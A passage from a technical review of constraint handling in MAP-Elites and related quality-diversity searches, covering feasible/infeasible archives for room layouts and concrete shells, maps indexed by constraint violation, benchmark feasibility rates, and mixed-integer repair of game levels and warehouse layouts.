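The experiments covered 34 graphs with four to ten rooms, including rings, chains and stars around a central room. Testing each graph on three types of grid gave 102 experiments, each with ten runs of 524,288 evaluations. Both archives had 16 × 16 cells.

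The descriptors are the compactness of the whole plan and the average compactness of its rooms. The compactness of a shape with area A and perimeter Π is

C = 2πA/Π².

A room of two by three units has a compactness of 0.38, while a corridor of one by six units, with the same area, has a compactness of only 0.19. The objective for feasible layouts is the average of 1 − E over all rooms, so it rewards only accurate areas.

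| Grid | Average feasible coverage | Average evaluations to first feasible layout | Runs with a feasible layout among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 38% | 430 | 75% |
| Hexagonal | 37% | 102 | 78% |
| Voronoi | 53% | 4,370 | 12% |

Feasible layouts were hardest to find on the Voronoi grid, but it ended with the highest coverage. Its flexible tiles can form nearly round plans as well as long, branching ones, which squares and hexagons can only approximate. Coverage on the two regular grids hardly grew after about 250,000 evaluations, and most runs filled the same cells. Sfikas and colleagues conclude that these runs had probably found every kind of layout the grids allow. Coverage on the Voronoi grid was still rising when the runs ended.

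Runs on the square grid needed 430 evaluations on average to find a feasible layout, but the number varied widely. Three quarters of the runs found one within the first 100 evaluations, so the remaining quarter must have needed more than 1,400 on average.

The infeasible archive is most obviously useful before the first feasible solution appears, but that phase took less than 1 per cent of a run, even when it lasted 4,370 evaluations. For the rest of the run, infeasible layouts supplied half of the parents. They may have helped the search reach distant cells, much as varied infeasible maps did in some of Liapis and colleagues' experiments, or feasible parents may have been a better use of those evaluations. The study does not compare FI-MAP-Elites with any other algorithm, so its coverage figures cannot show whether the infeasible parents helped.

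### Corridors, holes and dead ends

Sfikas and colleagues show sample layouts from the edges of the archive. When the whole plan has low compactness, most rooms are corridors of minimal width, and the layouts have many holes, dead ends and protruding edges. When the rooms have low average compactness, most are also corridors, but the layouts have fewer holes and a smaller footprint.

The objective does not discourage such rooms. In a ring of rooms, every room has a target area of 6, and a one-by-six corridor and a two-by-three room both meet it exactly. The constraints accept both shapes. Because the shapes differ in compactness, corridors occupy their own archive cells and rarely compete with ordinary rooms.

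Corridors appear on all three grids because the descriptors require rooms of low compactness, and a long, narrow room is the simplest way to combine that with a fixed area. On the square grid, the search cannot have produced them by making rooms only just wide enough to pass the 0.5-unit width rule, because a tile there is about one unit wide and the narrowest possible corridor is twice the required width. A hexagon with an area of one square unit has sides of about 0.62 units, so the openings between neighbouring hexagons also exceed the minimum. Only Voronoi tiles, which can have much shorter sides, allow a layout to reach 0.5 units.

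Corridors and dead ends can suit a maze-like dungeon, although the authors find layouts with compact rooms the most intuitive for dungeons and shooter arenas. In a home, a living room that consists of a winding passage would be useless, so constraints that accept one are too weak for designing homes, even if they are adequate for maze-like dungeons.

A designer could measure how much of the archive depends on narrow rooms by rerunning the search with a minimum room width of two tiles. Deleting layouts with narrow rooms from a finished archive is quicker but may leave too many cells empty, because those layouts may have displaced wider ones whose room areas were slightly less accurate.

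### Concrete shells with one displacement limit

For *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023), Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues worked with engineers from the firm AKT II on thin, curved concrete roofs. They built FI-MAP-Elites into Grasshopper, a visual programming tool for parametric design. The search moves the points that control the shell's shape, and a finite element program calculates how each shell deforms under load.

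The only constraint is an upper limit on displacement, which is how far a point of the shell moves when the shell deforms. The objective is to minimise elastic energy, which the shell stores as it deforms. The descriptors measure the shell's geometry, such as the height of its middle and the difference in height between its side arches.

Two of the three test cases used the same square shell, 16 metres wide and 7 centimetres thick, one with all four corners fixed and the other with the corners free to slide in one direction. The third was a 20 by 10 metre vault with four arches and 29 adjustable control points. Each FI-MAP-Elites run had 50,000 evaluations and two archives of 256 cells.

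The baseline was the genetic algorithm in Galapagos, an optimiser that comes with Grasshopper. It used a comparable number of evaluations to search for a single best shell. Sfikas and colleagues then sorted the feasible shells of its final population into the same grid. The results are averages over ten runs for the square shells and eight for the vault.

| | Square shell, fixed corners | Square shell, sliding corners | Four-arch vault |
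|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement limit | 5 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| Feasible coverage, FI-MAP-Elites | 94.3% | 88.9% | 66.9% |
| Feasible coverage, baseline | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Infeasible coverage, FI-MAP-Elites | 100% | 99.8% | 68.3% |
| Lowest elastic energy, FI-MAP-Elites | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Lowest elastic energy, baseline | 0.34 | 3.01 | 0.45 |

The baseline's final shells were so similar that they filled only one or two cells. But it found the best square shell with fixed corners, whose energy was about a tenth lower than that of FI-MAP-Elites' best. With sliding corners, the baseline's best shell stored four times as much energy as FI-MAP-Elites' best, probably because the population converged early on a poor design. FI-MAP-Elites also found the better vault.

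The infeasible archive helps to explain the empty cells in the feasible one. For the square shell with sliding corners, nearly every cell held an infeasible shell, but about 11 per cent of cells held no feasible one. The search could produce shells of those shapes, but all the ones it found exceeded the displacement limit. The vault's two archives had almost equal coverage, and in one illustrated run, all feasible vaults lay within a block of 13 by 14 cells. Most of the vault's empty cells therefore probably represent shapes that the control points cannot produce, not shapes that the displacement limit excludes. Sfikas and colleagues attribute the vault's lower coverage to the greater complexity of the problem, but they set the descriptor ranges by trial and error, and a tighter range would have raised the coverage.

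### What the baseline comparison can show

The gap between FI-MAP-Elites' coverage of 67 to 94 per cent and the baseline's of less than 1 per cent is mainly evidence for keeping any archive. The baseline is a genetic algorithm that looks for one best shell, so it is not designed to keep varied ones. The count also favours FI-MAP-Elites because its archive holds the best shells of the whole run, while the baseline's count covers only its final generation. The baseline also uses crossover, which FI-MAP-Elites does not.

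The study does not isolate the effect of the infeasible archive, because it doesn't compare FI-MAP-Elites with a version of MAP-Elites that has the same mutation and the same 50,000 evaluations but either rejects infeasible shells or ranks them below feasible ones in a single archive. Sfikas and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines may perform differently and suggest several for future work, including FI-2Pop and a multi-objective search.

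They describe the baseline's constraint handling as a form of penalty, but it behaves more like Deb's rules. Each shell's score is the average of a feasibility score and an objective score, both between 0 and 1. A feasible shell always has a feasibility score of 1, and an infeasible shell gets 0 for the objective. An infeasible shell therefore always scores below 0.5 and can't beat a feasible one, which scores at least 0.5.

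This handling worked, since the baseline's final populations contained only feasible shells in all three cases. This result is hard to reconcile with the study's remark that the baseline struggled to find feasible vaults. The study also set out to test whether two populations find feasible shells faster, but it reports results only for the end of each run. Just under half of the shells reported for FI-MAP-Elites are feasible, but this does not indicate failure, because the count includes both archives and one contains only infeasible shells.

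There is also reason to expect little from the infeasible archive in this problem, because the best shells probably lie well inside the feasible region, where Kimbrough and colleagues expected infeasible solutions to help least. Stiff shells have low elastic energy and low displacement, so improving the objective moves the search away from the displacement limit. The feasible vaults had a minimum displacement of 0.15 centimetres and a standard deviation of 0.11, so all of them were far below the limit of 6 centimetres. The infeasible archive favours vaults that only just exceed that limit. Their feasible offspring would often be too flexible to replace existing elites, though they could still fill empty cells.

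The baseline may be weak. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, notes that genetic algorithms remain the default in parametric design software, although benchmarks have repeatedly ranked them among the weakest options for short runs. Ambrosini compared Grasshopper's optimisers, including Galapagos, on a free-form concrete shell with 85 variables. After 15 minutes, two solvers from Ambrosini's own plug-in ended 48 per cent below the best of the existing tools. Those runs were much shorter than the 50,000 evaluations of the 2023 study, so the ranking may not carry over. But Ambrosini points out that comparing whole tools cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from that of its implementation or stopping rule. This limitation applies to the Galapagos comparison however long the runs are.

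### What a displacement limit leaves out

A shell that moves less than 5 centimetres may still be unsafe or impractical to build. Thin shells can buckle suddenly after moving very little, and the constraint does not cover stress in the concrete, headroom, the cost of formwork or the amount of material.

Leaving out a stress limit can make an overstressed truss look feasible, as a standard design problem shows. The trusses in *Statistical Firefly Algorithm for Truss Topology Optimization* (2026) must be as light as possible while keeping stress below 25,000 pounds per square inch and displacement below 2 inches. The best design has stress exactly at the limit but a displacement of only 1.25 inches, so stress alone determines how thin the bars can be. Without the stress limit, and ignoring the minimum bar size, one could divide every bar's cross-sectional area by 1.6. The truss would then weigh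 37.5 per cent less and just meet the displacement limit, but its stress would rise to 40,000 pounds per square inch.

The search for shells could not save material in this way, because the thickness was fixed and the objective did not reward lightness, but it could still concentrate stress in one place. The best vault from FI-MAP-Elites curves more sharply at two of its supports than the baseline's vault, and the study does not report the stress there. Low elastic energy makes severe stress less likely overall, but it is a total for the whole shell, so a shell with low energy can still have a local peak in stress.

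A taller or more folded shell has more surface area, so it needs more concrete at the same thickness. *Computationally Efficient Data-Driven Topology Design Independent from High-Infoentropy Initial Dataset* (2026) includes a shell problem with volume as a second objective alongside flexibility, and a further constraint limits the number of holes. In the 2023 study, extra concrete counts against a vault only through its weight.

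The best square shells had the forms that engineers would expect, such as barrel vaults when the corners could slide, so the search did not necessarily find exploits. Sfikas and colleagues present the other elites only as candidates for further investigation. A single constraint can be enough for that purpose if an engineer checks stress and buckling before relying on any design in the map.

### A user's choice among feasible apartments

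The interactive apartment study by Sfikas and colleagues uses the two archives to search in a direction a user chooses. The program shows four feasible layouts, and the user picks a favourite. The program then centres a window of 9 × 9 cells on that layout's position in both archives, which have 64 × 64 cells each. For the next 10,000 evaluations, it selects feasible and infeasible parents alternately from inside the window, but their offspring can be stored outside it. The program then shows four new layouts.

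Twelve artificial users tested the guided search, each following a simple rule such as preferring compact rooms. After ten choices, ordinary FI-MAP-Elites had higher coverage than the guided search in all 12 tests. When the program picked its four layouts from the corners of the window, the guided search had a higher average score for the user's taste in all 12 tests and a higher maximum in nine. These tests favour the guided search because every artificial user judged layouts by the same two descriptors that define the archive. The study tested no human users. Both methods had an infeasible archive, so the study does not show whether keeping one helps.

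An example in the longer version of the study suggests that a layout can satisfy the constraints without being "good enough", although the study says that any such layout ultimately is. One artificial user first chose a feasible apartment with many acute angles and awkwardly shaped rooms, and got mostly compact, square rooms only after ten choices. The user's taste in effect added a requirement that was missing from the constraints.

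The area rule also seems weaker than in the 2022 study, which limits the error of each room. The apartment study applies its threshold of 0.6 to the average over all ten spaces. A bedroom of 3 square metres instead of 15 would still leave an average of 0.92 if the other nine spaces were exact. Sfikas and colleagues also list a requirement that each space be suitably close to its target, which would exclude this apartment if the program enforces that requirement separately.

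### Strict design spaces and recent engineering work

A designer can also guarantee a requirement by restricting what the search can produce. In the 2023 shell study, Sfikas and colleagues mention earlier tests of FI-MAP-Elites on ventilation shafts, where designers supplied a strict design space. This ensured that solutions met the designers' constraints but limited the potential for surprising ones. In tests on simplified structural frames, the method was valuable for simple cases but did not scale to more complex ones, because designers had to define the entire range of allowed designs.

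FI-MAP-Elites has had little visible follow-up in engineering. In *Constrained Optimization*, Liapis's list of papers on this subject ends with the shell and apartment studies of 2023. Engineering searches from 2025 and 2026 mostly handle constraints in other ways, even when they use MAP-Elites. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, for instance, searches for robot workspaces with a single archive and describes its spacing rules as requirements that every candidate layout must satisfy.

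*A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets* (2025) compares MAP-Elites with two of its variants. All three produced thousands of rocket designs, but some of the elites were unstable. In the example archives, MAP-Elites had more unstable rockets than the variants did, and these were clustered in particular regions. Moving unstable rockets to an infeasible archive would keep them available as parents without counting them as usable designs.

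*SceneDesigner3D* (2026) rearranges furniture in rooms and keeps the layouts in a MAP-Elites archive sorted by the rough position of the largest objects. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, makes and evaluates the changes. To steer the search towards physically achievable layouts, one extension uses a planning program to work out how to move each object to its new place, temporarily shifting others out of the way.

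A search can also collect varied feasible designs without a separate archive. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) aims to offer stylists many safe car-front shapes. It treats all 13 predicted injury measures as constraints, each of which must stay below its safety threshold. It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm normally meant for balancing several objectives, because the algorithm favours solutions in sparsely populated regions. Without a grid, however, the designer cannot see which kinds of shape are missing.

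*Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* separates negotiable constraints from fixed ones, a distinction that would make an infeasible archive more useful to designers. In its example, a steel support structure for a marine contractor, the budget and construction time are negotiable, but the safety margin is not. The optimiser never recommends an unsafe design, but it can recommend a slightly late or expensive one if the people involved prefer it overall. FI-MAP-Elites stores both kinds of infeasible design in one archive under one feasibility score. In the apartment study, it would store a layout with a slightly undersized balcony, which a client might accept, alongside an unacceptable layout with a doorless bedroom.

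## Using constraint violations as the axes of the archive

A single feasibility score, as in FI-MAP-Elites, doesn't show which constraint a design breaks or by how much. Fioravanzo and Iacca keep this information by making each constraint's violation an axis of the archive. Their objective has no penalty term.

### From violations to cells

Fioravanzo and Iacca divide every axis into five bins:

- exactly 0
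- above 0 and up to 0.0001
- above 0.0001 and up to 0.01
- above 0.01 and up to 1
- above 1

If a solution satisfies an inequality constraint, its violation of that constraint is 0, no matter how large the margin. A solution with g₁(x) = −3 and g₂(x) = 0.005 therefore goes in the first bin of the first axis and the third bin of the second.

On the axis of an inequality constraint, only the first bin is feasible. On the axis of an equality constraint, the first two bins are feasible because the benchmark allows a tolerance of 0.0001 (Suganthan, 2010). A map with two inequality constraints therefore has one feasible cell out of 25, and a map with two inequality and two equality constraints has four out of 625. These cells lie together in the lower left corner of the map.

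A bin boundary always lies exactly on the feasibility boundary, so no cell mixes feasible and infeasible solutions. An infeasible solution can therefore never replace a feasible one. This holds without choosing a penalty weight, whereas a penalty function guarantees it only if the weight is high enough.

The user has to choose the bins. Fioravanzo and Iacca recommend basing them on knowledge of the problem, so that violations that are equivalent in practice share a bin. The bins can differ between constraints, since knowing a sensible tolerance for a budget doesn't help in choosing one for a bridge's sag.

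### Reading the price of a constraint

The slides *Bayesian Quality-Diversity for mixed variable problems* point out that specifications written as constraints can still change early in a project. Knowing what loosening a constraint would gain is therefore useful at that stage.

Suppose a designer wants the cheapest footbridge that sags no more than a set limit and is finished by a set date. An invented map, with costs in thousands of euros and three bins per axis, might look like this:

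| | On time | Up to 1 week late | 1 to 4 weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sag within the limit | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Up to 1 cm over | 88 | 87 | 86 |
| 1 to 5 cm over | 85 | 84 | 70 |

The cheapest bridge that meets both requirements costs 100. Allowing an extra centimetre of sag would save 12, while allowing an extra week would save only 2, so the sag limit is the one worth renegotiating. Relaxing both constraints further would save 30 if done together, but only 15 and 3 if done separately. A different type of bridge may become possible when both are relaxed, and a user who relaxed one constraint at a time would miss it.

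If every late bridge cost more than 100, the deadline would not be keeping the cost up. Surry and Radcliffe (1997), in *The COMOGA Method*, call an inequality constraint active if a solution lies exactly at its limit. Constraints that are active at the optimum are typically the ones worth relaxing. Surry and Radcliffe also drew a forerunner of Fioravanzo and Iacca's map, a three-dimensional diagram with the violations of two constraints as horizontal axes and cost as height. The map is in effect this diagram seen from above and divided into cells, each holding the lowest-cost solution found there.

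These savings need careful interpretation. A saving of 12 probably requires almost the full extra centimetre, because the cheapest bridge in a bin tends to be near the bin's upper limit. If the search has explored the feasible corner less thoroughly than its neighbours, the difference in cost between them overstates how much the constraint adds to the cost of a bridge.

### Results on 18 benchmark problems

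Fioravanzo and Iacca tested the method on the 18 minimisation problems that Mallipeddi and Suganthan (2010) defined for a competition that year. Each problem has up to four constraints and comes in versions with 10 and 30 variables. Each run used 200,000 evaluations for 10 variables or 600,000 for 30, and the first 2,000 were of random solutions. They ran the method 25 times on each version of each problem with each of three configurations: small mutations, large mutations, and small mutations with crossover.

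The table gives the share of runs that found at least one feasible solution. Ranges run from the worst configuration to the best.

| Problems | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C7, C8, C14, C15 | 100% | 100% |
| C18 | 80–92% | 100% |
| C2 | 36–52% | 24–36% |
| C17 | 36–52% | 44–64% |
| C10 | 0–44% | 0–48% |
| C9 | 0–20% | 8–48% |
| C16 | 8–16% | 0–8% |
| C3, C4, C5, C6, C11, C12, C13 | 0% | 0% |

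The five problems in the first row have only inequality constraints. All others have at least one equality constraint except C13, which has only inequalities but was never solved. Its feasible region has a volume of approximately zero. C18 has an equality constraint, but its feasible region has a non-zero volume. The size of the feasible region therefore explains the results better than the type of constraint.

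Two specialised algorithms did far better. εDEag, which combines the ε-constrained method with information about the slope of the constraints, found feasible solutions in every run on all versions except C12 with 30 variables. ECHT-DE, which combines four constraint-handling techniques, did the same on all except C11 and C12.

On the problems where MAP-Elites always found feasible solutions, its best objective values were several orders of magnitude worse than εDEag's, except on C1 with 10 variables. Its best values also depended heavily on the configuration. On C14 with 10 variables, the best feasible value in 25 runs was about 2 × 10¹⁴ with small mutations alone and about 10⁵ with crossover added.

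This undermines the map's main use. If the score in the feasible corner can be wrong by a factor of a billion, the difference between that corner and its neighbours may reflect the search more than the constraint. On seven problems the corner was empty, so the map could not show how much satisfying the constraints changes the score. Fioravanzo and Iacca nevertheless consider the maps valuable to practitioners, and their published examples show high-scoring solutions that break some constraints. But they did not check any score difference from a map against the true difference, for instance by running εDEag on a problem with a relaxed constraint.

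Their figures for the average violation are also unreliable, because many are negative and their formula cannot produce negative values. The feasibility rates do not depend on these averages.

### Too little pressure towards the feasible corner

Fioravanzo and Iacca suspect that the search lacks a bias towards the feasible region. They take this explanation from Runarsson and Yao's *Search biases in constrained evolutionary optimization* (2005), which analysed methods that treat violations as extra objectives to minimise. Such methods need no penalty weights, but they can evaluate too many infeasible solutions. *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2003) compared this approach with penalties on common benchmark problems and found it neither efficient nor effective.

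The selection pressure towards feasibility is weak. If all 625 cells of a map with two inequality and two equality constraints were full, uniform selection would take only 0.64 per cent of parents from the four feasible cells, or about 3,800 in a run of 600,000 evaluations. FI-MAP-Elites takes half of its parents from feasible cells.

Equality constraints also make the first feasible solution harder to find. Suppose a constraint requires one variable to equal 3, with a tolerance of 0.0001, so the permitted window is 0.0002 wide. A normally distributed mutation with a standard deviation of 0.1 lands in that window at most once in about 1,250 attempts, even if the parent is only 0.001 away. The narrow bins keep such parents, but being closer hardly improves their chances because the mutations stay the same size. Larger mutations make the odds worse, which fits the poor results of that configuration.

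Fioravanzo and Iacca offer a related explanation for the partial successes. Except for C10, the equality problems that MAP-Elites sometimes solved have only separable constraints, whose terms each contain one variable. Mutation changes each variable independently, so it can reduce these terms one at a time.

A search can use violations and still favor feasible solutions. Surry and Radcliffe's algorithm, COMOGA, selects some solutions only by their violations and others only by their objective value. It continually adjusts the balance between the two to keep a fixed share of the population feasible. On a set of problems that Michalewicz had studied, COMOGA was the only method that found feasible solutions in every run. Drawing a fixed share of parents from the cells nearest the feasible corner would be a simple equivalent in MAP-Elites, but Fioravanzo and Iacca did not test one.

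### A proof that infeasible cells can help

For some problems, an archive sorted by violation is provably useful. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) studied set cover, where the goal is to choose the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all m elements. Their descriptor is the number of elements covered, so violation falls as the descriptor rises, and a collection that covers 97 of 100 elements falls short by three. Only the last of the m + 1 cells, for collections that cover all m elements, is feasible.

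The proof follows a greedy algorithm. MAP-Elites first finds the empty collection. From there it can add one set at a time, always the one with the least weight per newly covered element. Each addition leads to a cell closer to full coverage, and each cell keeps the lightest collection found, so later offspring cannot undo this progress. In expected polynomial time, the search reaches a full cover that weighs at most ln m + 1 times as much as the lightest possible one, or about 5.6 times as much for m = 100 elements.

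Qian and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that has the same mutation and a population as large as the archive, but makes every solution compete with all the others and heavily penalizes infeasible ones. On some instances, this algorithm needs exponential expected time to get near the optimum, because it can get stuck on a poor but feasible cover. MAP-Elites keeps light, incomplete collections that it can build into a better cover.

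The result is consistent with the benchmark. Set cover has a single constraint with whole-number violations, and adding one suitable set always brings a collection closer to feasibility. The equality problems have no such series of steps to feasibility, because the last step must hit a very narrow target.

### Which remedies researchers have tried

The most important improvement Fioravanzo and Iacca proposed was a dedicated technique for equality constraints, such as the ε-constrained method. They also proposed local search within cells, better mutation operators, and surrogate models, which predict the results of slow evaluations. Their later book chapter, *MAP-Elites for Constrained Optimization*, reports the same experiments and still lists these ideas as future work.

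Others have since tried surrogate models, though not on a violation map. Brevault and Balesdent (2023), in *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems*, train Gaussian processes to predict the objective, the descriptors and each constraint. To decide which design to simulate next, they calculate the expected violation of each constraint as

EV = ĝ · Φ(ĝ/s) + s · φ(ĝ/s),

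where ĝ is the predicted value of the constraint, s is the uncertainty of the prediction, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. A design predicted to lie exactly on the limit, with s = 0.1, has an expected violation of 0.04. If the prediction is 0.1 inside the limit, the figure falls to about 0.008. The search considers only designs whose expected violation is below a threshold for every constraint.

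On test problems that included an aircraft wing and a sounding rocket, the method needed up to 100 times less computation than ordinary quality-diversity algorithms. It uses infeasible designs to help train its models but admits only feasible ones to its archive, so the archive can't show how much performance each constraint sacrifices. The neural network in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* guides a search that keeps infeasible solutions, but the archive sorts spaceships by shape rather than by constraint violation.

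Fioravanzo and Iacca also suggested combinatorial problems, where theorists have made progress. Besides the work on set cover, *Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for the Knapsack Problem* (2022) studied MAP-Elites-based algorithms for packing the most valuable load within a weight limit. With a carefully designed two-dimensional archive, these algorithms find an optimal packing in expected pseudo-polynomial time, which grows with the size of the numbers in the problem.

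### The number of cells

With five bins per axis, k constraints produce 5ᵏ cells. The eight requirements for room layouts in Sfikas and colleagues' 2022 study would need 390,625 cells, and each of their runs had only 524,288 evaluations. Most of these cells would describe combinations of failures that are not worth inspecting.

Violation axes also don't separate feasible designs from one another. If all the constraints are inequalities, every feasible design falls in the same corner cell, which holds only one solution. A user who wants many kinds of feasible design must add ordinary descriptors, which multiplies the number of cells again. Adding one violation axis to the concrete shell archive would increase it from 256 cells to 1,280, which is manageable, so the method best suits problems with one or two negotiable constraints.

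For larger numbers of constraints, Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest replacing the grid with a Voronoi archive, which divides the space into a chosen number of regions. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) notes that in very high-dimensional spaces it is hard to predict how much of the space solutions can reach, and therefore how strongly they will compete. In a violation map, the borders of Voronoi regions also do not generally coincide with the limits of feasibility, so the region around the feasible corner would include slight violations. A solution that narrowly breaks a constraint could then displace a feasible one, as it can with a weak penalty.

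### Unwanted solutions on a violation map

A violation map keeps known kinds of unwanted solution visible and labels them. Suppose its axes measured violations of the two constraints on bullet hell levels, the ten-bullet rule and the cap on spawners. The empty level would sit at the far end of the bullet axis, where nobody would mistake its survival score for success. If survival rose steadily along that axis, the designer would also learn that the objective rewards breaking the rule.

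A level where ten bullets move slowly along the top edge of the screen lies in the feasible corner, because no axis measures whether the bullets threaten the player. On a map with only the two violation axes, all feasible levels compete for one cell, and the first with a perfect survival score keeps it, so this level could keep out one that demands constant dodging. An ordinary archive sorted by entropy and risk would probably put the two levels in different cells.

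Learned descriptors could separate some of these cases. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns its descriptors from the solutions. On a robot arm with restricted joints, the algorithm outperformed MAP-Elites with a hand-made grid, which would have had to be designed around the restrictions to compete. Such an algorithm might put harmless and dangerous levels in different cells, but it would not label either kind as unwanted.

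If the designer notices the harmless level, they can add an axis that measures how often bullets come near the player. They then have to run the search again to recover the levels that lost to the harmless one.

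## Repair and construction methods that enforce constraints before evaluation

A violation map requires evaluating many infeasible solutions. If each evaluation is a long simulation and infeasible designs are of no interest, a designer may prefer to evaluate only designs that satisfy the constraints. Rejecting infeasible candidates before evaluation discards most candidates when feasible ones are rare. The designer can instead repair infeasible candidates or construct each candidate so that it always satisfies the constraints.

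### Damage and repair in room layouts

Sfikas and colleagues repair their room layouts with a script. Each mutation first damages the parent with one to three random operations. These may delete a room, shrink it, expand it into its neighbours or remove some doors. On the Voronoi grid they may also move the points that define the tiles. The result is usually infeasible, and the script then works through five steps:

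1. Put each missing room back as a single tile, next to the rooms it should connect to if possible.
2. If a room is in several pieces, keep one at random and delete the rest.
3. If two rooms that need a door between them do not touch, expand them along the shortest path until they meet.
4. Enlarge or shrink any room with a very wrong area until its area error is below 0.4.
5. Delete misplaced doors and add missing ones at random positions.

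In one five-room example, the damage deleted room 3 and moved some points, which separated a tile from room 2. The script made the layout feasible by putting room 3 back beside room 1, deleting the stray tile, giving rooms 2 and 3 one more tile each, and replacing a misplaced door.

The script is likely to repair a layout, but success is not guaranteed. For instance, if the path in step 3 crosses a third room, the expansion could split that room, and step 2 does not run again. The infeasible archive complements the script by storing the layouts it fails to fix.

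The script also stops as soon as a rule is satisfied. A room with a target of 10 square units can have an area just above 6 after step 4, and optimizing the objective then has to bring it closer to the target. Any repair that changes as little as possible will tend to produce designs that barely satisfy the constraints.

### Finding the smallest edit

A mixed-integer linear program can replace the script. It describes the repair as a set of linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers, and a general-purpose solver finds the cheapest solution. For a grid of tiles, let x(v,o) be 1 if tile v has type o after the repair and 0 otherwise, and let x⁰(v,o) be the same for the broken design. The simplest version is

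minimise Σ |x(v,o) − x⁰(v,o)| over all tiles v and types o,
subject to Σ x(v,o) = 1 over all types o, for every tile v,

together with the rules of the domain. Each changed tile adds 2 to the first sum, so the solver changes as few tiles as possible.

Rules about numbers are easy to add. "Exactly one door" means that the door variables sum to 1. Reachability takes more work, and the usual solution is to model it as a flow of water. The player's tile supplies water, and every tile that the player must reach consumes one unit. At each tile,

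supply + inflow = consumption + outflow,

and no water may leave a wall. If a wall cuts off the key, the key's unit of water cannot arrive and the equations have no solution. The solver must then open the wall or move something.

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, introduced this method for levels of a simplified *Zelda* game. They trained a neural network on 50 human-made levels and generated 1,000 new ones. A level was playable if it had one player, one key and one door, the player could reach the key and the door, walls enclosed the level, and enemies took up less than 60 per cent of the available space. Before repair, 24.3 per cent of the generated levels were playable, and after repair, all of them were. A repair took 0.13 seconds on average.

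The repair program assigns a penalty of 1 for moving an object by one tile and 10 for deleting it. Counting changed tiles would treat the two alike. In one level, an enemy stood in a gap in the outer wall, and the count-based repair overwrote it with a wall tile. With the separate penalties, the solver swapped the enemy with a neighbouring wall tile, so the level kept all three enemies.

The equations must be written for each game. *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) reduces this work by stating the rules through the general interface of Sturgeon, a constraint-based level generator, so other applications can reuse the encoding.

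### Warehouse layouts with MAP-Elites

*Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of repair with MAP-Elites. Robots carry goods between workstations at the edge of a warehouse and shelves in the middle. The objective is throughput, the average number of tasks the robots finish per time step. The descriptors are the number of separate groups of shelves and the average distance a task requires.

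Each mutation changes a few tiles at random, usually one or two. The solver then finds the nearest layout that satisfies these rules:

- Robots can reach every tile that is not a shelf.
- Every shelf touches at least two endpoints, the tiles from which robots access shelves, and every endpoint touches a shelf.
- The number of shelves equals a fixed target.
- The area around the storage zone stays as it was.

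Only the repaired layout goes to the simulator, which runs it five times for 1,000 time steps. Each search had 10,000 such evaluations. Zhang and colleagues also tested a faster method, developed by Varun Bhatt and others, in which a neural network predicts the results of both the repair and the simulation, so the search simulates only promising layouts.

They then ran the best layout from each search ten times for 5,000 time steps. A run fails if more than half of the robots are waiting at once. The table gives the share of successful runs and, in brackets, the throughput in those runs.

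| Storage area | Robots | Human layout | MAP-Elites | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 9 | 60 | 0% | 80% (4.08) | 30% (4.28) |
| 12 × 17 | 90 | 0% | 100% (5.80) | 100% (5.91) |
| 32 × 33 | 200 | 0% | 100% (6.27) | 100% (6.30) |

The human layouts are better than their zeros suggest, because Zhang and colleagues chose the numbers of robots at which those layouts began to fail. With few robots, human and optimised layouts had similar throughput. In the largest warehouse, though, the optimised layouts could handle more than 300 robots, and the human one fewer than 150.

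Every search in the study used repair, so the results do not show how much it helped. Rejecting invalid layouts would have been wasteful, since any mutation that adds a single shelf breaks the rule on the number of shelves. Repair took up to two minutes per layout, but a simulation could take ten.

The program also keeps some valid layouts out of the archive. A layout is valid if the tiles that robots use are connected, but the equations require all tiles other than shelves to be connected. They therefore exclude any layout with an unused tile enclosed by four shelves, even though such a tile would be harmless. Zhang and colleagues chose the stricter rule to avoid wasting space.

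### When the search relies on the repairer

The simulator scores the repaired design, so a candidate's score includes the effect of whatever the solver added. A nearly blank warehouse could become an elite if the solver happened to place the shelves well. The archive would still contain a good layout, but the search would have improved little at producing one without the solver.

If the algorithm stores the repaired design, that design's offspring inherit the repair, but if it stores the input to a generator, every new design needs repairing again.

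The second case arises in *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the warehouse study. The method uses CMA-MAE, a variant of MAP-Elites for continuous parameters, to evolve small neural networks that draw a layout by repeatedly updating each tile according to its neighbours. A network trained on a warehouse of 36 by 33 tiles can draw one of about 100 by 100, which would be too slow to optimise directly.

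To discourage reliance on the solver, Zhang and colleagues added a reward for layouts that need little repair:

f_opt = f_res + α · Δ,
Δ = Σ eᵢpᵢ / (n · max pᵢ).

Here f_res is the throughput after repair, and α sets the size of the reward. The sum runs over all n tiles. eᵢ is 1 if the repair leaves tile i unchanged and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the tile's weight. In the warehouses every weight is 1, so Δ is the share of unchanged tiles.

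In the small warehouses, α made no significant difference to throughput with 200 robots. The table shows the results for the large warehouses. In the "even" warehouse, robots visit all workstations equally often, while in the "uneven" one they visit those on the left five times as often as those on the right.

| Large warehouse | α | Unchanged tiles | Repair time | Runs without congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
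| Even, 1,400 robots | 0 | 95% | 229 s | 0% |
| | 1 | 84% | 9,278 s | 0% |
| | 5 | 99% | 20 s | 90% |
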